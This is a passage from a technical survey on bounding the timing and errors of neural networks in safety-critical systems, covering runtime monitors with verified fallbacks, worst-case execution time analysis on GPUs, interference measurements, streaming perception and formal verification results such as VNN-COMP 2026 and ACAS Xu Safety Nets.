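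In one test, a motor-driven arm had to keep a pendulum upright, with a new command every 4 ms. The researchers estimated the region of angles and speeds from which the safe controller can recover:

$$x^\top P x < 1$$

Here $x$ lists the two angles and their speeds, and the matrix $P$ determines the region's shape. The safe controller takes over when the pendulum leaves this region, and the monitor also checks that the network's commands keep arriving. The network regains control only when $x^\top P x$ falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. The monitor only needs to check whether the safe controller can still recover from a command's effect, not whether the command was good.

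When someone pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability and the safe controller brought it back. In a second test, a network steered a rover along a corridor while the safe controller limited its speed near obstacles. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within one 100 ms cycle. The rover still reached the end of the corridor when a simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands.

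These tests are not a worst-case proof. A single bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check, so the monitor should predict each command's effect. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because the timing was tight and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They checked the region by simulation, which they acknowledge gives no absolute guarantee.

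The timing evidence also consists of measurements. The longest of 10,000 round trips to the pendulum's network took 3.976 ms, just under the 4 ms period. If a command from the network is late, the safe controller can act instead. The system cannot tolerate a late monitor or safe controller, yet the paper reports only measured times for them too.

### A learned scheduler with a checker

Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026) apply the same division to scheduling in *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*. Their system runs neural networks on six specialised chips (accelerators). Some networks have hard deadlines, while others serve clients' requests with soft deadlines. Every 5 ms, a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) proposes which job should run where.

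Before the system starts, engineers compute a reference schedule for the hard jobs alone that meets every deadline even if each job takes its worst-case execution time. A deterministic checker accepts a proposal only if the system can return to this schedule. By the end of the proposed stretch, the system must have finished all the hard work that it would have finished under the reference schedule. Any hard job it completes must meet its deadline, and every intermediate result must be ready by the time it is used in the reference schedule. If the checker rejects a proposal, the system follows the reference schedule for that stretch and drops the proposed soft work.

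Blanco and colleagues prove that every hard job meets its deadline no matter what the learned scheduler proposes. The checker that screens these proposals may reject some safe ones, because an exact test would take too long.

In simulations, no hard job missed its deadline. When soft requests arrived every 40 ms on average, 98.29% met their deadlines. At one request every 10 ms, 81.41% did, compared with 59.50% under the best competing scheduler. The worst-served client got only 62.05% of its results on time, although the lowest target for any client was 70%.

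With the checker switched off, the learned scheduler met 99.8% of hard deadlines after training with a heavy penalty for each miss. For a job that runs 30 times a second, that would mean a miss about every 17 seconds.

The proof takes the worst-case execution times (WCETs) as given. In the experiments, the running times came from profiling each network layer, so a guarantee for a real chip would still require safe bounds on those times. The checker also deals only with timing, so it does not prevent wrong answers.

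### The proof obligation

The whole system must meet the same requirement as in the worst-case position, but the learned component doesn't have to meet it alone.

| Part | What the engineer has to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It accepts no result that would make the system unsafe | Worst case |
| Switch | It hands over while the fallback still has time to finish | Worst case |
| Fallback | It finishes within its WCET and is safe in every situation where it may take over | Worst case |
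| Learned component | Its results are good enough, often enough, to be worth using | Average |

A wrong estimate in the last row should affect only performance. This helps when developers retrain a network, because they can keep the worst-case evidence if the monitor doesn't depend on the network. The pendulum's monitor meets this condition, but a cascade that relies on a network's own confidence doesn't, because retraining can change how often the network is confidently wrong.

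### Where the approach is hard to apply

A safe fallback has to exist. The rover can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. A fallback for perception is harder still to find, since a verified program that recognised every pedestrian would make the network useful for little except saving time. In related work on cascades, Abdelzaher, Agrawal and colleagues recognise that a classifier that always succeeds may not be available. They allow a threshold instead, such as classifying at least 92.5% of inputs in the long run, so an answer is guaranteed only on average. Baruah and colleagues mention asking the driver to read a partly hidden road sign, but nobody can calculate the driver's worst-case response time.

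Frequent use of a fallback can also be dangerous. If the fallback is an emergency stop and the network is late on 1% of frames, a car will try to stop every few seconds. Abdelzaher and colleagues warn that unnecessary avoidance manoeuvres can create new hazards. The network's average performance may therefore affect safety, and the engineer has to include the harm from false alarms in the safety case.

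The monitor has to detect wrong results as well as late ones. A clock is enough to detect late results, but detecting wrong ones requires other information, such as the pendulum's angle sensor readings or the rover's laser distance measurements. In aircraft collision avoidance, Safety Nets fall back on the original decision tables where nobody has verified the network. A monitor for a pedestrian detector has no such table, and the detector's own confidence is a poor substitute. Abdelzaher and colleagues chose not to rely on classifiers' confidence because it can be wrong in individual cases.

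The two-stage model also needs a lower bound on the value of each learned component's result. In the example, B must guarantee at least 3, because C can guarantee only 7 of the required 10. If engineers can prove nothing about B, they must set its guaranteed value to 0, and it is no longer safe to start with B. Agrawal and colleagues call such bounds a major "ask" of the research community, but see no other way to use learned components safely and effectively.

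Their model also assumes that the system can measure the value of each result as it runs. A robot may be able to measure its progress along a route, but measuring the value of a pedestrian detector's results would require knowing which pedestrians it had missed. Abdelzaher and colleagues add that summing the values treats the components as independent, but the outputs of their own seven classifiers had correlations between 0.43 and 0.93.

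Simplex needs no lower bound on the quality of the network's output, because the safe controller can do the whole job from any state in which it takes over. The system must therefore reserve enough time for the fallback on every run, including the great majority in which it isn't needed.

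## Can a neural network's running time be bounded on modern hardware?

To ensure that a fallback can take over in time, engineers must know the longest it can take to run. They need the same figure for every task on the processor to build a worst-case schedule. They can calculate such bounds for small networks on simple processors; the racing-car network, for example, always finishes within 82.83 ms. But most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations in parallel. Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange (2025), in *Bounding the WCET of a GPU Thread Block with a Multi-Phase Representation*, call static timing guarantees for GPU programs an open problem with no generally acceptable solution. A network's calculations are very regular, so they are seldom the obstacle, but engineers lack a trustworthy model of the chip.

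### How static timing analysis works

Static timing analysis calculates a bound without running the program. The analysis tool splits the compiled program into blocks, which are sequences of instructions that the processor always executes from beginning to end. It then builds the control-flow graph, with an arrow from each block to every block that can come next. It uses a model of the hardware to bound the time of each block, then looks for the path through the graph with the longest total time.

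For example, a program can calculate the output of one artificial neuron with 100 inputs by multiplying each input by a weight, adding up the products and replacing a negative sum with zero. Running times are in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor.

| Block | Task | Longest time | Runs on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set the sum to zero | 10 | 1 |
| B | Multiply one input by its weight and add the product | 8 | 100 |
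| C | Keep a positive sum | 2 | 0 |
| D | Replace a negative sum with zero | 3 | 1 |
| E | Store the result | 5 | 1 |

A layer of 1,000 such neurons contains 1,000 branches and therefore $2^{1000}$ paths, far too many to try one by one. The usual remedy is integer programming. The tool ignores the order of the blocks and works out only how often each one can run, by maximising

$$\sum_{b} c_b\, x_b$$

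where $c_b$ is the longest time of block $b$ and $x_b$ is the number of times it runs. For the neuron, the constraints are $x_A = 1$, $x_B = 100\,x_A$, $x_C + x_D = x_A$ and $x_E = x_C + x_D$. The maximum is 10 + 800 + 3 + 5 = 818 cycles. Engineers can add constraints to exclude paths that can't occur. If two branches test the same condition, for example, they always go the same way.

The input barely changes this program's running time, since a positive sum takes 817 cycles instead of 818. The loop's limit of 100 matters much more, because without it the running time would have no upper bound. Finding such limits in ordinary software can take a lot of work, but in a network with fixed layers they follow from the layer sizes, which the developer chose before training.

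In some designs, the amount of computation depends on the input. A network with early exits may skip its later layers on some inputs, but the bound has to include every layer and every exit test. Many detectors also end by comparing pairs of boxes to remove duplicates. With 20 boxes there are 190 pairs, but if the program allows up to 1,000 boxes, the bound has to cover 499,500 pairs.

The running time of text generation is even harder to bound. A language model runs the whole network once for each token, so if answers usually take 200 tokens and the program allows 4,000, the bound is at least 20 times the usual time. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose AI models drove a real Toyota Corolla, which could keep moving under its last command while the model chose the next one. The median time from a model's previous action to its next motion command was 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra and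 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. Part of that time depends on how long the model reasons before it acts, which nobody fixes in advance.

### A whole image network on a conventional processor

The tool ACETONE translates a trained network into plain C code for aircraft computers. Each layer becomes a short piece of sequential code made of loops with known limits. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) applies ACETONE to a network modelled on GoogleNet, an image recognition network, and uses the static analysis tool OTAWA to bound each layer's running time.

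The bounds add up to 29 billion cycles per image, or 29 seconds on a 1 GHz processor. Two early layers account for 83% of the total. Dividing the work among four processor cores reduced the total by only 8%, to 26.8 billion cycles, because most layers before the later, branching part of the network have to run one after another. The bound for the branching part fell by 46%.

These bounds apply to a simpler processor, because OTAWA has no model of the newer chip used in the experiments. The network took 2.42 billion cycles on one core of the newer chip. Comparing this with the 29-billion-cycle bound doesn't show how pessimistic the bound is, because the two figures are for different processors.

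The measurements show a weakness in the four-core bound. Loading the input took 3.4 times as long when all four cores did it together, because they competed for the same memory. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues do not study this interference and instead add a margin to every bound to account for it, so a guarantee would require proof that the margin is large enough. Even on a single core, one layer took about twice as long in one of ten runs as in the others.

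Still, this bound covers every layer of a recognisable image network, and it suits the way aircraft makers work. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues report that the industry is not yet ready to install dedicated accelerators, and that certification costs usually limit critical systems to four cores or fewer. However, a detector that needs an answer every 33 ms would have to be hundreds of times smaller than this network, or run on a much faster chip.

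### What defeats the hardware model

Block B takes 8 cycles only if each weight is already in the cache. If the tool can't prove that a weight is there, it has to count a fetch from main memory. If a fetch takes 100 extra cycles, the bound for the neuron rises from 818 to 10,818 cycles, even if nearly every weight turns out to be in the cache. When several cores or programs share a memory, the delay also depends on what the others are doing.

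An engineer who simulates a program with the longest time for every step can still underestimate its worst-case running time. Jeanmougin and colleagues give an example in which three groups of threads take turns on a processor. When two steps finish early, a different group gets the next turn, and the whole job ends later than if both steps had taken their longest.

GPUs make both problems worse. Manufacturers build them to maximise average throughput, as Carle explains in *Timing predictability of GPUs*. A GPU program runs in many threads at once, which the chip groups into warps. The threads in a warp, usually 32, execute the same instruction together. When one warp has to wait for data, the hardware switches to another. This keeps the chip busy but makes each warp's finishing time depend on the others. NVIDIA has not disclosed the rule for choosing the next warp, and Carle considers it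 very hard to determine by experiment. Branches also affect timing, because if threads in the same warp take different sides of a branch, the warp has to run both sides in turn.

Jeanmougin and colleagues avoid the undisclosed rule by calculating a bound that holds for any scheduler that never idles while a warp is ready. They divide each warp's run into phases of execution and phases of waiting. In the worst case, a warp is held up by every execution phase of every other warp, so a block of warps takes at most

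$$\max_{w}\Big(T_w + \sum_{v \ne w} E_v\Big)$$

where $T_w$ is the time warp $w$ takes alone and $E_v$ is the time warp $v$ spends executing. In their example, a warp takes 14 cycles alone and executes for 9 of them. Two such warps together take at most 14 + 9 = 23 cycles.

The bound was tested on 583 kernel runs from a standard set of GPU programs, using a simulator configured like an NVIDIA chip. With a realistic memory delay, the bound was on average 12% or 15% above the simulated time, depending on the scheduling rule, and never more than about 40% above it. Across all the memory delays tested, the largest excess was 72%. For matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, the bound was closer to the simulated time when the GPU had more work to do. The excess for an optimised version was 8.5% with 32 warps and 40% with four.

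An engineer could easily accept that much pessimism, but the simulated chip was much simpler than a real one. It had no data cache, and memory requests never delayed each other. The simplified memory alone made the programs run 2.3 times faster on average. Each test used a single block of threads, whereas a real kernel may use many blocks that compete for memory. The researchers also took each program's path from a simulated run because they knew of no tool for finding the worst path through a GPU kernel. This hardly matters for kernels with fixed loops and no branches, such as those in ordinary neural networks.

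A network usually consists of many kernels, whose order can also vary. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism*, point out that when several kernels are ready at once, users can't predict the order in which the GPU will run them. Their method adds artificial dependencies to make the kernels run in a fixed sequence of groups, and gives each kernel in a group a share of the GPU that matches its workload. Compared with earlier methods, this reduced the worst-case time of a whole task by up to 32.8% and the measured time by up to 21.3%. But calculating the worst-case time requires the longest time of each kernel, which nobody can yet determine for a real GPU with a static analysis like the one above.

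### Interference in practice

Without a usable model, engineers have to measure running time, and the results depend heavily on what else the computer is doing. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) tested the same image classifier on the CPU and the GPU of an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for use inside devices. A result was due every 100 ms. To create load, other programs kept the CPU, memory, disk and radio busy.

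| Processor | Mean, no load | 99th percentile, no load | Mean, loaded | 99th percentile, loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |
| GPU | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms |

The load had no meaningful effect on the classifier's answers, so both versions would have passed an accuracy test. Swami cautions that the two versions also used different software and number formats, so the processor may not explain the whole difference.

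The GPU was lightly loaded in this test, with about 11 ms of work every 100 ms. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) tested much heavier loads in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*. For each of six networks, they found the highest rate at which it could run alone without a timeout, meaning an inference that takes longer than its time slot. They then started a second copy on the same GPU and gradually raised its rate.

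NVIDIA offers several ways to keep such programs apart. Multi-Instance GPU divides both the processors and the memory in hardware. On the A100, a data-centre chip, it kept timeouts close to zero for a medium-sized network, though larger networks still had some timeouts at high rates. Green Contexts, a software feature that also works on smaller boards, reserves processors but not memory. On the Orin Nano it failed to isolate the two networks, apparently because of limited power. Running both brought the board close to its 20-watt limit, and the GPU's clock speed suddenly dropped to about half. On a similar board with a higher power limit, the timeouts almost disappeared. An analysis that counts cycles would miss this effect, because each cycle takes about twice as long.

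The CPU can also delay the GPU. In most systems it receives each camera frame, starts the work on the GPU and waits for the result. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ran five image classifiers 50,000 times each while other programs loaded the CPU. The program that controlled the GPU had a CPU core to itself. One classifier had a median time of 0.83 ms, but its slowest run still took about 98 ms longer than its fastest. A camera running at 30 frames a second would deliver about three frames in that time.

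Sinha and colleagues at NVIDIA propose removing the CPU from the processing of each frame. The CPU starts a program on the GPU once, and the GPU then checks for new frames, processes them and sends out the results. Under the same load, the fastest and slowest runs differed by at most 0.086 ms for each of the five classifiers. In a complete system they built with a camera and a display, this design reduced the slowest response from 18.83 to 13.35 ms and also reduced the mean, from 16.2 to 12.81 ms.

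The method requires a fixed clock speed and a fixed share of the GPU's processors, but it does not control competition for the shared cache or memory. When Sinha and colleagues ran five loops at once, each on its own processors, the slowest times were longer than with a single loop. They describe their results as empirically verified predictability and suggest that timing analysts could work on fixed loops, but they do not calculate a safe bound.

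### The price of predictability

Some researchers design the processor itself to be easy to analyse. *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor of the same name in which each core works only with its own small memory. A separate management core copies data in and out according to a timetable fixed before the program runs. Main memory is the only remaining source of variation in timing, and the timetable has to allow for its slowest response. Because the timetable is fixed, the flow of data can't depend on the input, which suits standard image networks but not those that skip some work on easy inputs.

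The prototype runs on a reprogrammable chip that engineers use to try out designs. The best version, with eight cores, takes 4.33 seconds to multiply two matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers. The workstation GPU in Sinha and colleagues' experiments does three quarters as much arithmetic in under a millisecond. Much of the gap comes from comparing an experimental prototype with a mature commercial chip, so it overstates how much speed the design gives up for predictability. The prototype's running time varied very little over 100 runs, but Kirschner and colleagues tested only this multiplication, not a whole network, and did not calculate its WCET.

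Giving each network its own processors can reduce a commercial GPU's throughput. *DARIS* (Babaei, 2025) describes a scheduler for several networks with soft deadlines on one GPU. With the image classifier ResNet50, the GPU completed 498 inferences a second when the networks could share processors and 374 when each had its own.

| Measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Separate processors for each network (Babaei) | 25% fewer inferences per second |
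| Half of the Orin Nano's GPU for one network (Martín and colleagues) | 38% to 45% lower maximum rate for that network |
| A predictable rule for choosing the next warp (earlier work cited by Jeanmougin and colleagues) | 50% longer running time on average, and up to 124% |
| A safe bound for a block of threads on a simplified GPU (Jeanmougin and colleagues) | 12% to 15% more reserved time on average than the simulated runs took |

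When one network is given half the GPU, a second network can use the other half. Unused time reserved for a pessimistic bound is harder to recover, because only work that can tolerate interruption or delay can fill it.

DARIS avoids that drawback by giving up the guarantee. It schedules jobs using the longest running time it has recently observed, because Babaei considers worst-case estimates for shared GPUs too pessimistic. No high-priority job missed its deadline in the main experiments, even though the load was 50% above the researchers' reference for a fully loaded GPU. Some low-priority jobs did, up to a quarter of them in the least favourable configuration. This trade-off may suit a video service, but in a car, a recent maximum is least reliable when conditions have just changed, such as at the first crowded junction after an hour on the motorway.

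### The scene changes while the network computes

An answer that arrives on time can still be out of date. A detector's output describes the scene in the frame it started from, and people and cars have moved since then. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, introduced a way to measure time and accuracy together. Whenever a new frame arrives, they compare the true positions of objects at that moment with the most recent output the detector has finished:

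$$L_{\text{streaming}} = L\big(\{(y_i,\ \hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)})\}_{i=1}^{T}\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true scene at time $t_i$, and $\varphi(t_i)$ identifies the last output finished before then. $L$ can be any ordinary measure of error. When an output is slow, the previous one stays in use and becomes less accurate as objects move, but the delay doesn't count as a missed deadline.

Suppose a cyclist crosses the road at 5 metres a second. If a detector makes no mistakes but takes 100 ms per frame, its output is 50 cm off when it arrives and a full metre off just before the next output replaces it. A cruder detector that takes 30 ms and misplaces objects by 10 cm is never more than about 42 cm off with a camera running at 30 frames a second. A test on still images would rank the slower detector higher.

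When Li and colleagues took processing time into account on city driving videos, average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, fell from 38.0 to 6.2. A better balance between speed and accuracy, together with software that tracked objects and forecast their movement, raised it to 17.8. Simulating an unlimited number of GPUs raised it only to 20.3, because each frame still took time to process.

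They also found that a detector can sometimes produce fresher outputs by waiting. The original detector needs 60 ms for a slow frame. If the camera delivers a frame every 33 ms, the newest frame is already 27 ms old when the detector finishes. Starting on that frame immediately would make the next output 87 ms old, whereas waiting 7 ms for a new frame would make it 60 ms old.

A bound on running time also simplifies the accuracy problem. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) notes that if a detector always finishes before the next frame, the benchmark compares its output with that frame every time. Developers can therefore train the detector to predict one frame ahead. If the detector is slower, the benchmark may compare its output for the first frame with the third, and the detector may skip the second frame entirely.

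Driving simulations show how much delay a vehicle can tolerate. In *SWIFT* (2026), a driving network scored 75.6 when its commands took effect after 100 ms, 50.2 after 500 ms and 11.3 after one second, though longer delays in this test also meant fewer decisions per second. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a much sharper limit. The simulated car completed at least 91% of its routes with up to 100 ms of added delay, but with 200 ms it completed at most 8% and collided on at least 83%. The tolerable delay evidently depends on the vehicle, the route and the controller, so an engineer can't simply reuse a deadline from another system.

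Average delay alone isn't enough to predict driving performance. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) found that steady running times over several frames also matter, and that one of its two driving networks had a pronounced tail of slow frames.

Engineers also have to time the whole chain from camera to command. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a driving network that met a 1.2-second deadline when timed alone. On the vehicle, with the steps before and after the network included, the median time was 1.50 seconds and every plan was late. In *DrivingBench*, the Corolla travelled a median of about 4 metres between the last image Astra received and the moment the car accepted Astra's next command.

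### What would settle the question

Carle believes that an accurate timing model of a GPU is possible if NVIDIA provides the implementation details, and suggests building a predictable GPU if some mechanisms prove too dynamic to model. Documentation would let engineers replace assumptions about the chip with facts, but it wouldn't guarantee a useful bound. Even with a perfect description of the cache and memory, a timing analysis tool might have to assume the slowest response at almost every access.

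A safe bound for a full network on a commercial accelerator would be more convincing, provided it covered camera data transfer and interference from other programs. The bound would only need to fall within the deadline. Otherwise, the engineer would still need a smaller network or a fallback, or have to settle for a probabilistic estimate such as a pWCET.

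## Can a neural network's errors be bounded for every input that matters?

A worst-case guarantee needs a limit on the network's error for every allowed input, as well as a limit on its running time. Researchers can now prove such error limits for small networks whose inputs are a few physical measurements, such as the distance and bearing of another aircraft. For camera images, they can usually prove only that the network's answer stays the same when particular pictures change slightly.

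Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. For a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a required property $\psi$ of the output, the claim is

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x))$$

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out that a test checks a single input, whereas a proof covers every input in the set $X$, which may be infinite. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input in $X$ that breaks the property. If they show that none exists, they have proved that the property holds for all of $X$.

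### Interval propagation by hand

The simplest way to cover a whole set at once is interval propagation. The verifier starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons. Each neuron replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x+1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

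Suppose $y$ is a steering command that must not exceed 1.5. Over the whole input range, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2, and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. Therefore $y$ is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are safe but loose. The output is $x+1$ for negative $x$ and 1 otherwise, so the true range is 0 to 1. An output of 2 would require $x = 1$ for the first neuron and $x \le 0$ for the second. Interval propagation allows this impossible combination because it treats the neurons as independent.

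A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the input range and trying again on each piece, a method called branch and bound.

| Input range | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Bounds on $y$ | At most 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | undecided |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | proved |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | proved |
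| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | proved |

The pieces from −1 to 0, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 cover every input, so the property holds.

If the limit were 0.9, the input $x = 0.5$ would be a counterexample, since it gives an output of 1. If the limit were exactly 1, the property would be true, but interval propagation could never prove it. On any piece of the interval from 0 to 1 with width $w$, the upper bound is $1 + w$, which stays above 1 however small the pieces are. An undecided result is therefore not evidence of an error, but it can't support a guarantee either, just as a running-time bound above the deadline can't guarantee that the deadline will be met.

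Better verifiers bound each neuron with straight lines that depend on the input. In the example, $h_1$ always equals $x+1$ and $h_2$ is never below $x$, so the output is at most $(x+1) - x = 1$. This proves even the strictest true limit without any splitting. Using the fact that $h_2$ is never below 0 instead would give a looser upper bound of $x+1$, which goes up to 2. The leading tools adjust the slopes of the lines automatically to find tight bounds.

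Bounds usually get looser from layer to layer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) works through a network with four hidden neurons in two layers. Interval propagation gives an output range of −56 to 32, while the exact range is −33 to 18.89. A verifier can also split on neurons instead of inputs, treating negative and positive values as separate cases for each neuron whose range includes both. Fifty such neurons can produce about a quadrillion combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

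### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 3,373 properties in the main track, each with a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them, or 94%. Some of its results were:

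| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
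| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| All main-track networks | | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

Almost a third of the properties concern the tiny sentence classifiers. Without them, the share of properties decided falls to 91%. The entrants also vote on which benchmarks count towards the main track, so the total doesn't represent networks in use.

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN decided every VGG-16 property but only 62% of those for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The VGG-16 properties cover changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image, and changing only a few pixels probably leaves most neurons with narrow ranges. Transformers contain more complicated operations, which are harder to bound with straight lines. The designers of the transformer benchmark had also removed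 the images that a simple method could verify.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. That result needs checking because the benchmark's designers had also removed most images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues caution that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal when a verifier reports false proofs. On other benchmarks, the organisers gave ACT ten penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Because verifiers can contain mistakes, the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no such penalties and decided 3,108 properties. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

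A correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that when an output is extremely close to a limit, numerical details in the software can determine whether it counts as a violation. An engineer would have to add a margin for rounding on the actual device, much as Valot and colleagues set a margin for differences between a trained and a deployed model.

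*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes SCEPTER, which extends one form of abstract interpretation to larger networks. Abstract interpretation passes simplified descriptions of sets, such as ranges or straight-line bounds, through a program. Much of this computation depends only on how the neurons are connected, so SCEPTER does that part once for each network design and reuses the result for new weights and new sets of inputs.

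SCEPTER ran DeepPoly, a widely used straight-line analysis, to completion on ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, which has 13.6 million. The other DeepPoly tools in the comparison completed networks of at most about 968,000 neurons. Completing the analysis doesn't prove a property, because the final bounds may still be too loose. But SCEPTER's extra speed helps with splitting, where a verifier analyses the same network repeatedly. With a limit of 25 seconds per property, SCEPTER proved 68 properties on which an established tool using the same splitting procedure ran out of time.

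### Collision avoidance, from ten properties to every table entry

The ACAS Xu networks in the competition come from a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system looks up its advice, such as "strong left", in precomputed tables. The original tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. One version of the horizontal table, about 180 times smaller, still exceeds 2 GB, but a recent flight management computer has only 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, to reproduce the advice.

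In 2017, a verifier called Reluplex was used to check ten properties of these networks. One property limits the network's score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools each decided all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination.

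The ten properties rule out only certain kinds of bad advice, so a network that satisfies all of them may still give wrong advice elsewhere. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) sets a much stricter requirement, that the system agree with the table on every entry. The paper uses two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

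HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories. Each network receives the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading. The table has 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings, so each network has 53,792 possible input combinations. Each of the nine VCAS networks has four inputs, with 4,053,465 possible combinations.

Together that is about 38.6 million inputs, few enough to test them all in about half an hour at the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation. They compare each network's advice with the original table and store every input where the two disagree, along with the correct advice, in a table of exceptions. In operation, the system checks the exceptions first and uses the network only if the current input isn't among them.

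| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

A network with lower average accuracy needs a larger exception table, but the combined system still gives the right advice on every listed input. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the networks on the same data, which is acceptable here because the system, unlike a photo classifier, has no unseen inputs. Of the many designs they tried, those with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. The final systems took an average of about 20 and 46 microseconds per answer on the workstation's CPU. These averages don't bound the worst case, but the system needs to give only one answer a second.

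Christensen and colleagues report that the combined systems are much smaller than the 4 GiB a table-only implementation of ACAS X would need. That comparison overstates the saving, because HCAS and VCAS cover a much simpler problem than ACAS X. A plain list with one byte of advice per input would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets take. The study is better evidence for the guarantee than for the saving in memory. They estimate that storing the exceptions more compactly would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB.

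The guarantee also holds only at the listed inputs. The 41 bearings are 9 degrees apart on average, and the system rounds each measurement to the nearest listed value. An earlier Safety Net avoided this gap by dividing a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and using verifiers to prove agreement throughout each box. Its networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second and has 53,792 inputs per network. The full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion, which would make it much harder to enumerate. A network that matches the table is also only as safe as the table's advice.

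### No table of correct answers for pedestrians

Enumeration works for HCAS and VCAS because the inputs are few and the original table contains the right answer for each one. Camera images meet neither condition. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image with 256 levels for each colour value has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions. Even with unlimited computing time, an engineer would need an independent way to decide which of them contain a pedestrian.

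*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that it may be unclear what correctness even means for a network, and according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), writing a full functional specification is often impractical, if not impossible. The field has therefore concentrated on local robustness, which is easy to define. For a sample image $x_0$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, the network must satisfy

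$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(x_0)$$

The condition on the left means that each colour value differs from the corresponding value in the sample by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, each value can change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

A proof of this property covers only images close to the sample image. A photograph of the same pedestrian taken from one step to the left will usually differ by far more than 8 levels in many pixels, so it needs a new proof. If the test images include nobody in a wheelchair, no proof covers people in wheelchairs. The proof also doesn't show that the network was right about the sample itself. Checking that requires someone to label the image.

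The largest change that a network provably tolerates also varies from image to image. Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured it for 12 classifiers of handwritten digits in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They found no significant difference between training and test images, which suggests that the results extend to new images of the same kind. This statistical evidence about a population of images does not prove how much change a network tolerates for any particular new image.

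### Specifications that use a second network

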